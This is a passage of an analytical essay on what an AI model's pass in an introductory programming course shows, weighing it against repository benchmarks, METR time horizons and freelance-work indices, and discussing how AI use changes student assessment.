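Students benefit from familiar questions too. Yan and colleagues distinguish a problem's intrinsic difficulty from its effective difficulty in an exam, which is lower for students who have already practised the problem in a question bank. They also suggest that problems that models solve quickly may be close to "template-based training". If a course mostly examines practised templates, a model that knows them has learned much of what earns marks.

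If a model can combine the patterns in new ways, this argument is a good defence of the claim that it can do first-course exercises. A student who knows how to filter and count can write a function that averages only the negative numbers without having seen that exercise, while someone who has memorised `average_positive` as a whole may not be able to.

The defence doesn't work for questions in which the familiar pattern gives the wrong answer. One example is the tracing item with `insert(0, n)`, since adding to the end of a list is more familiar. Another is the question with the commented-out line, which GPT-4 got wrong. Much of debugging also involves finding such discrepancies, since faulty code often looks like code that works.

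## Whether passing predicts the ability to do programming work

A model that can solve any new exercise of the kind set in a first course may still be unable to do the work of a professional programmer. Passing the course supports a claim of broad competence only if models that succeed on the exercises also tend to succeed at that work.

### What the exercises leave out

A teacher who writes an exam question decides in advance what the program should do, whereas a programmer at work may have to find this out. Suppose a library has used its loan program for five years, and the librarian complains that the reminders are wrong. The program might be sending reminders for books that readers have already returned, or it might be counting days when the library is closed. The programmer first has to find out what the librarian wants.

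The programmer then has to find the relevant lines among thousands that other people wrote, and change them without breaking anything that depends on them. There is no autograder, so the programmer also has to choose the tests, which should include a loan that runs over a public holiday. Somebody else will have to maintain the new code, so it should fit the structure of the old. The programmer also has to judge how much to change. Correcting one reader's due date would leave the fault in place, while rewriting the whole reminder system would probably add new faults.

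### How well a first course predicts later performance

Teachers expect students who pass a first course to cope with the next one, and perhaps with a programming job, but only after several more years of study. A student's pass is therefore partly a prediction about future learning. A model doesn't normally go on to further courses after its release, because its developers train a new model instead. Anyone who relies on a model's pass needs evidence of what it can do now.

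Even for students, it is uncertain how strongly a grade in a first programming course predicts later performance. McCracken's and Lister's studies both found weak skills among novices, but they can't measure that relationship because they didn't follow the students into later courses or jobs.

A study that followed students into a second course would face a selection problem. Most students who fail the first course never take the second, so a university can compare the two grades mainly for those who passed. Among these students, effort may matter more than the difference between a C and an A, so the correlation between the two grades may look weak even if nearly everyone who failed would have struggled in the second course. Predicting job performance is even harder, because a job doesn't have the kind of exams and deadlines that the two courses share.

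Researchers can give a model more advanced work directly and see how it does. Catir, Claesson and Tsoupidi (2025), in *Evaluating Code Generation of LLMs in Advanced Computer Science Problems*, gave four AI tools three problems from first courses and nine from more advanced ones. Each tool wrote programs in Python, Java and C, and the researchers ran every program on 1,000 test cases. About three quarters of the 36 programs for the first-course problems passed every test, compared with 3 of the 108 programs for the advanced problems.

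Some of the advanced problems are notoriously difficult. One is to find the smallest number of boxes that will hold a person's belongings. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, wrote a program that fills one box until the next item doesn't fit, then starts another. The program gave the right number in 75.4% of cases. For these tools, which are now old, success in a first course was a poor predictor of success a year or two later in the same degree.

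### Real software issues in 2023

In 2023 GPT-4 passed every test that counts in PE1 and PE2. The same year, *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) introduced a test based on 2,294 issues (reports of faults or requests for new features) from 12 popular Python projects.

The researchers started with about 90,000 pull requests, which are proposed code changes. They kept those that the project had accepted, that resolved an issue, and that made at least one failing test pass. A model receives the text of the issue and the project's code, which averages 438,000 lines, and has to write its own change. It succeeds only if the tests for the issue pass and the older tests still pass. The human solutions edit about 33 lines on average.

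Claude 2 did best in the original experiments, resolving 1.96% of the issues. GPT-4-turbo, a later version of GPT-4, resolved 1.31%, and GPT-3.5 resolved 0.17%. The two OpenAI models ranked in the same order as in the Python courses, but no one could have predicted from GPT-4's passes that GPT-4-turbo would fail on almost 99% of real issues.

The setup explains part of this failure. The models couldn't open files or run tests, and a search program chose which files they saw. At one setting, the search program missed every file that needed changing in almost half the cases. But GPT-4 resolved only 3.4% of the issues even when Jimenez and colleagues showed it just the code around the lines the human programmers had changed.

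### Repository benchmarks since then

OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024, after software engineers had checked its 500 issues for faults. In February 2026, when the best score was 80.9%, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting results on the benchmark.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 issues that its o3 model didn't solve consistently. Engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In one, the tests require a function called `get_annotation`, which the issue doesn't mention, so a correct solution that uses a different name fails. OpenAI also tested three models from different companies for contamination, and all three could reproduce solutions or details of some issues from memory.

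OpenAI considers 82 of the 500 issues flawed, and extremely difficult or impossible to solve as written. The model that had reached 97% by September 2026 failed only 15 issues, so it must have passed at least 67 of the flawed ones. It may have guessed some of the solutions, but it likely remembered many of them. The 97% therefore probably overstates how often the model could resolve issues in an unfamiliar project.

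OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, with longer and more realistic tasks. On its 731 public tasks, the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Then OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and the company withdrew its recommendation. Some tests lower scores by rejecting correct solutions, while others inflate them by accepting incomplete ones.

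### Whether maintainers would accept the code

Maintainers may reject code that passes every test. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, asked four maintainers of three SWE-bench projects to review 296 changes written by AI agents using five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the automated tests.

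Maintainers also reviewed 47 changes by human programmers that the projects had accepted, without being told which changes came from people, and approved only 68%. To allow for disagreement among maintainers, METR treats that figure as the maximum, so a model with an approval rate of 34% gets an adjusted score of 50%. The adjusted scores were on average 24 percentage points lower than the automated test scores. Maintainers often objected to code quality, but some changes broke other code or didn't fix the original problem.

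METR doesn't conclude that the agents were incapable of writing acceptable code, because they had only one attempt, whereas programmers usually revise their work after a review. Maintainers didn't count missing tests against the agents, since nobody had asked them to write any. The results therefore don't measure how well agents choose tests.

Pass-or-fail marking also hides the difference between a good solution and one that barely works. *FrontierCS* (Mang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) used 156 problems with no known best answer and scored each solution by its quality. On a problem about packing shapes into a grid, a human expert filled 87% of the space and GPT-5 filled 47%. Both answers were valid, but GPT-5 had stopped much too early. Newer models may well do better.

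### How long a task can be

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a human expert. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts that it will succeed half the time. METR mostly pays skilled contractors to do the tasks, gives the same tasks to the model and fits a curve to the results. If t is the human time and h is the 50% horizon, the curve has this form:

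probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

A larger β means the chance of success falls more sharply as tasks get longer. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, has a 50% horizon of about 12 hours. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which uses METR's data, gives the model's 80% horizon as only about 70 minutes. Together these figures imply a β of about 0.6 and a 93% chance of success on a ten-minute task, so the short programs in a first course are far below the model's limit.

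The 93% is only a rough estimate. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that, for tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes, difficulty for AI hardly changes with the time people need. Most exam questions fall within that range, so if the finding applies to them, a question that takes people three times as long may be no harder for a model.

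The 12-hour figure is uncertain too, with a 95% interval from about 5 to 60 hours. Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that there are few very long tasks and that estimates of how long they take humans are often guesses. ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that a systematic error in these human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The horizons' doubling rate changed by less than 10% in every version of that analysis, so the evidence for rapid progress is stronger than the evidence for any particular horizon.

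METR's tasks are also tidier than most work. They come with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and don't require knowing a company's existing code. METR compares a two-hour task to what a new employee could do in two hours, since someone who already knew the project would be faster.

By January 2026 the newest models could do all but a few of the tasks, as METR (2026) acknowledged when it enlarged the set. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) was METR's next update, published in November. It added much longer tasks and some that require judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one of these, models had to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff didn't consider any of the designs useful. That is research rather than ordinary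 programming, but it resembles deciding what is worth building, which is part of a programmer's job.

### Paid freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) collects 240 projects that human professionals had already completed. The projects took a median of 11.5 hours and cost a median of $200. An AI agent gets the brief and the files it needs for each project, and human evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least equal to the professional's.

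The best agent in October 2025, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which got full marks on Tartu's first programming test, succeeded on 2.1%.

Much of this contrast has nothing to do with programming. The index includes video editing, architecture and graphic design. It leaves out back-end development (the parts of a website that users don't see), desktop applications and any work that requires talking to the client. Agents did fairly well on projects that needed only code, such as interactive charts. The index is therefore a better measure of whether AI can complete paid work in general than of whether it can program.

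Scores have risen quickly since then. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives these results from November 2026, along with two newer tests of coding agents:

| Model | FrontierCode 2.0 | FrontierSWE v2 | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 49.1% | 69.9% | 41.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 62.3% | 21.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 65.5% | 20.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 32.4% | 56.3% | 17.9% |

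Fable 5.2's score on the index is more than 16 times the best score from 13 months earlier, but the model still falls short of the professional on most projects.

### Why a pass no longer separates strong models from weak ones

A test has a ceiling effect when many test-takers score so close to the maximum that their scores can't show how much better some are than others. GPT-4 got 91 of the 107 questions right on the PE1 tests in 2023, so no later model can beat it by more than 16 questions. A model that can work on a large project for hours gets the same passing result as GPT-4.

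Bayes' rule shows how much a pass should change our minds. Suppose a model is either "strong", meaning that it can do most ordinary programming work, or "weak", meaning that it can only write short exercises. The probability that a model is strong, given that it passed, is:

P(strong | pass) = P(pass | strong) × P(strong) / [P(pass | strong) × P(strong) + P(pass | weak) × P(weak)]

Suppose we think, before the test, that there is a 50% chance that the model is strong. Assume also that a strong model passes the course 99% of the time and a weak one 90% of the time. A pass then raises the probability that the model is strong to 0.495 / (0.495 + 0.45), or 52%, while a failure lowers it to 0.005 / (0.005 + 0.05), or 9%.

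A harder test has the opposite pattern. Suppose that strong models pass a demanding test of work on an unfamiliar code base 60% of the time, and weak ones 5% of the time:

| Test (invented numbers) | Strong models that pass | Weak models that pass | Chance of "strong" after a pass | Chance of "strong" after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First course | 99% | 90% | 52% | 9% |
| Work on a large code base | 60% | 5% | 92% | 30% |

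Passing a course was better evidence when weak models usually failed. If only 20% of them passed, a pass would raise the probability from 50% to 83%. That rate may have been closer to the truth in the early 2020s, when GPT-3 failed all ten tests in PE1 and PE2. As more weak models become able to pass, a pass becomes less informative, even if the exam stays the same.

The strong evidence that current models can program comes from tests that sample the work itself, by having them change real software or finish long tasks. These tests have faults, but the faults are too small to explain the progress since 2023. Even if the people who asked for the work would reject half of Fable 5.2's successes on FrontierSWE v2, it would still have completed about 35% of the tasks. Given that evidence, learning that a model had also passed an introductory course would hardly change anyone's estimate of how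 well it can program.

A failure in a first course would be more surprising, but only if it reflected a lack of ability. Suppose that slips like the two that earned zeros at Tartu cause one in 15 models that would otherwise pass to fail, whether they are strong or weak. With the other invented numbers unchanged, the chance that a failing model is strong would rise from 9% to 32%.

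## What a model's pass shows about the exam and the students

A pass in a first course may add little to what we know about a current model, but people also draw conclusions about the exam. Many think an exam must be bad if a model can pass it.

### The bad-exam argument

Mbakwe, Lourentzou and colleagues (2023), in *ChatGPT passing USMLE shines a spotlight on the flaws of medical education*, make this argument about the licensing exam for American doctors. They write that ChatGPT "lacks thoughtful reasoning like humans" and conclude from its passing score that the exam mostly tests rote memory. For a programming exam, the argument would be:

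1. The model can't program.
2. The model passes the exam.
3. Therefore, the exam doesn't test the ability to program.

This follows only if nothing can pass a good test of an ability without having that ability, and a calculator is a counterexample. Suppose a teacher gives eight-year-olds 20 multiplication problems to find out who is ready for word problems. A calculator would get all 20 right, even though it can't solve a word problem. But the children don't have calculators, and those who haven't learned to multiply will get most of the answers wrong, so the teacher can still use the test to find out who is ready.

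The first premise is also much weaker than it was. In 2023 it was reasonable to say that GPT-3.5 couldn't program in any broad sense, but that claim is hard to defend for models that finish long tasks in real software. If a model can program, it ought to pass a good programming exam.

Mbakwe and colleagues may still be right about the medical exam. They point out that good doctors also need humility, courtesy and a strong work ethic, and that multiple-choice questions make medical knowledge look more certain than it is. But these criticisms are based on the exam's questions and would be just as valid if ChatGPT had failed.

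A model's pass counts against an exam if students could use the same method. Suppose a teacher sets the same 30 questions every year, and a model passes because it has memorised answers posted online. Students can find and memorise those answers too, so some may pass without being able to program. The teacher can check for this by giving half the class new questions of similar difficulty and comparing the two halves' scores.

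Oral exams have the same weakness. Teachers at the workshop that Akbar and colleagues describe said that any set of questions leaks once the first group of students has answered it. One teacher hands out the questions in advance, because a memorised answer is easy to notice in conversation.

Students, like models, can also use clues in the answer options. A teacher could check newly written questions for such clues by giving a model only the answer options. If it scored well above chance, the options would probably be giving the answers away.

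### Testing what machines can do

A different objection is that schools shouldn't spend time on skills that machines already have. No More Marking's *If we are setting assessments that a robot can complete* quotes the economist Daniel Susskind, who thinks it's a bad sign that schools still teach mathematics so routine that free apps can do it. The reply is that students can't reach the problems that are hard for computers without first working through easier ones. Chess teachers still teach the moves and basic openings, although computers have beaten the best players for decades.

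This is a good reason to keep tracing and short functions in a first course, but it doesn't establish how much time to spend on them. *Toward AI-Resilient Assessment in Computer Science Courses in an AI-Native World* (Shrivastava, 2026) calls the calculator analogy "useful but incomplete". Engineers still need to understand arithmetic, but an engineering course would waste time grading long hand calculations.

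Teachers at the workshop disagreed about which programming skills will last. One had designed a course on reading code because she expected students to read far more code than they write. Six months later, after spending a week in which one model wrote code, another reviewed it and no person read it, she doubted that students would need to read code at all.

### Marks for unsupervised work

If a student can pass by handing in a model's work, marks for unsupervised work no longer show what the student can do alone. This is why the EPFL pass rates matter, whether or not the courses' questions are good.

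The effect on a course grade depends on how much the exams count. *Integrating Large Language Models and Evaluating Student Outcomes* (Vadaparty, Smith and colleagues, 2025) describes the course behind *CS1-LLM*, in which exams make up 55% of the grade. A student with full marks for everything else would need only 15 of the 55 exam points, or 27%, to reach 60% overall. A separate minimum exam score, like the one at George Washington University, would prevent this.

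Racovan, May and colleagues (2026), in *Argus*, compared homework with supervised written exams in a C programming course at Purdue University. Their software, Argus, gives homework a higher score if it contains signs of AI use. These include features of C that the course doesn't teach, and bursts of at least 30 new lines at 15 or more lines a minute, which suggest pasting.

| Spring semester | Average Argus score | Correlation with exam marks |
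|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1.1 | 0.16 |
| 2022 | 0.5 | near zero |
| 2023 | 2.0 | near zero |
| 2024 | 1.8 | −0.24 |
| 2025 | 4.2 | −0.45 |
| 2026 | 11.9 | −0.54 |

In 2026 the staff also reviewed the most suspicious homework by hand and flagged 267 of 584 students. The flagged students averaged 61.9% on the exams, compared with 73.5% for the rest. Those with one flagged assignment averaged 69.4%, and those with eight or more averaged 54.4%.

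The comparison doesn't prove that AI lowered anyone's marks, because students who were already struggling may have been more likely to use it. The flagged students' average is high enough to show that many of them could do a good deal alone, but their homework was no longer reliable evidence of how much.

An economics course at Brown University is a more extreme case. The 59 students who completed it averaged 95.7 on a take-home midterm and 48.8 on a supervised final (Topaz and Bahl, 2026, *What exam scores can and cannot prove about unauthorized AI assistance*). The correlation between the two scores was only 0.06, whereas an earlier study of 18 courses, from before the public had modern AI assistants, found 0.59 between unsupervised and supervised exams.

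Nerves or a harder final could have lowered the average, but students who did well on the first exam should still have tended to do well on the final. Topaz and Bahl estimate that, with causes like these, the correlation between the two scores would be roughly 0.4 to 0.7. They also warn that a final on very different material could have removed the correlation without any cheating, and that no one can tell from the scores which students used AI.

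### The same marks from different work

Marks can stay the same while students change how they work. In *Changes in Coding Behavior and Performance Since the Introduction of LLMs*, Zhang, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) studied a cloud computing course at Carnegie Mellon University, taken almost entirely by graduate students. One of its programming tasks stayed essentially the same for ten semesters, five before ChatGPT's release and five after. The researchers compared 2,066 submissions from 721 enrolments.

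Between autumn 2022 and spring 2025, the median number of submissions rose from two to three. Students also changed three to four times as many lines between submissions, depending on which of the paper's figures one uses, and their final programs got longer. Each new submission improved the score by less. Nearly everyone still ended with full marks, so these changes were not visible in the final scores.

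Zhang and colleagues suspect that students were pasting in code from language models, which tend to rewrite more than a user asks for. That is plausible, but the course prohibited AI, and the researchers don't know who used it. Students who made larger edits did slightly worse on their individual projects (a correlation of −0.16), but the same relationship existed before ChatGPT and explains less than 3% of the variation in scores. The study had no supervised test, so it is better evidence of a change in working habits than of a loss of skill.

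*Three Years with Classroom AI in Introductory Programming* (2026) also found no significant change in assignment scores across several years of a first course. Students in the course could resubmit their programs until they passed every test, which may be why the scores changed so little.

### What students can do without AI

Researchers have to test students without the tools to find out whether they learn less. Bergh and Vassar (2026), in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, gave students three introductory C tasks and analysed the results of 55 of them. Students with ChatGPT scored 89% on the tasks, and those with an ordinary web search scored 69%, but the ChatGPT group remembered less on a test immediately afterwards. This is stronger evidence than Purdue's that AI itself affects learning, although it covers only three tasks, not a whole course.

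Results from whole courses are more reassuring. Students in Vadaparty and colleagues' course learned with GitHub Copilot from the first week but took most of their exams without it. Their final exam included seven questions on tracing or explaining code from an earlier international study, whose students had learned without language models. The Copilot students did about as well as the earlier students on six of the questions and 11% better on the seventh, where they had to explain a loop's purpose in plain English.

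The comparison is rough because students at this university may have started out stronger or weaker than the international average. None of the seven questions required students to write a program, and the course had deliberately reduced its emphasis on writing code from scratch. The results are good evidence that students can learn to read code while using AI, but they don't show whether these students could write code as well as earlier students. About a quarter of survey respondents said they relied on Copilot too much.

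Fowles, Falor and colleagues (2026), in *Allowing Generative AI in CS1 with Code Review Interviews*, made a closer comparison. In autumn 2025, a first course at Utah State University began to allow AI but required a 15-minute interview about each week's program, with the interview counting for 70% of the assignment mark. On two supervised exams identical to those of the previous two years, average scores changed by less than 2.5 percentage points, and none of the differences was statistically significant. The interviews may have protected students' learning, but the course also replaced its lectures with videos and supervised exercises that term. These exams, too, tested reading code more than writing it.

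### Four responses and what they certify

In 2023 Savelka and colleagues advised teachers against building "GPT-proof" tests around the models' weaknesses, because those weaknesses would soon disappear. They also recommended testing critical thinking and creativity, partly because models did worse at these, but that advice also relies on a weakness in the models. Most current proposals instead change the conditions of the assessment or what earns marks. Akbar and colleagues' workshop, which 73 people joined in July 2026, is a useful record of how teachers have tried these changes, though it measured nothing and attracted teachers who already wanted change.

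A supervised exam shows what a student can do alone, in a limited time, on short tasks. Several teachers at the workshop use supervised exams to assess any learning goal that AI would undermine, so homework can serve as practice. Universities are already moving toward supervised exams. Topaz and Bahl report that Princeton's scheduled take-home finals fell from 168 in spring 2025 to 49 a year later. But a two-hour exam can't show whether a student can plan and maintain a large program, or work well with AI.

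An oral exam on submitted code shows whether the student can explain it. One teacher at the workshop found that students who had written their own programs answered within 30 seconds, while others spent the full ten minutes searching their code for the first answer. But students can learn to explain a model's program without being able to write one. Several teachers therefore ask students to change the program on the spot. Success at this is better evidence of the understanding Naur had in mind.

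The main obstacle to oral exams is staff time. *Explain Your Code* cites a first course in which two five-minute oral exams for each of 628 students took about 180 staff hours, or 17 minutes per student. It used an AI examiner instead to ask 247 students in an operating systems course three questions each about their code, at an average cost of at most $1.37 per sitting. The students' oral scores had almost no correlation with the quality of their code (−0.07) but a moderate one with their average grades across the degree (0.42). This suggests that the submitted code was a poor guide to how well students could explain it. But language models gave both the oral and the code quality scores, and nobody has yet compared these with human examiners' judgements.

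Supporters of larger projects with AI allowed argue that students will use AI at work, so courses should set tasks that neither the student nor the model could manage alone. In one advanced course, students spent a semester rebuilding about half of a commercial system that had originally taken about a hundred programmers a year to build. A good mark for such a project shows that a student or team could produce that result with the tools they had. It doesn't show what any of them could do without those tools, and it may partly reflect who could pay for a better model.

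Project marks may also hide differences in skill. In Vadaparty and colleagues' course, students with earlier programming experience scored about 3 points higher on exams, but the groups did not differ significantly on projects, where they could use Copilot. The researchers welcome this as a sign that projects narrow the gaps between groups, but note that most project marks were close to the maximum. In the systems programming course with 700 students, more students failed the in-person tests after the teacher introduced an open-ended project. She thought they had "deluded themselves into thinking they were learning when they weren't".

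**Grading what a student adds to AI.** Shrivastava proposes that teachers first collect the best programs they can get from AI, then give extra credit only for improving on them. Software measures each program on several scales, such as speed and use of memory, with higher scores being better. If F is the set of the best AI scores and s is the student's, the student's "surplus" is:

surplus = HV(F ∪ {s}) − HV(F)

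HV stands for hypervolume, which with two scales is the area the scores cover. Suppose one AI program scores 8 for speed and 3 for memory, and another scores 4 and 7. Their rectangles, measured from zero, have areas of 24 and 28 and overlap by 12, so together they cover 40. A student's program that scores 6 on both scales raises the total to 46, for a surplus of 6. A program that scores 4 for speed and 6 for memory adds nothing, because the second AI program is as fast and uses memory better.

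A positive surplus shows that the program offers something the chosen AI programs didn't. The improvement might have come from a newer model rather than the student, so Shrivastava suggests adding design reports or oral checks. The proposal is for advanced courses. In a first course, a model can already write a correct `average_positive`, and a beginner can add almost nothing to it. Shrivastava accepts that introductory courses may still need short tests without AI.
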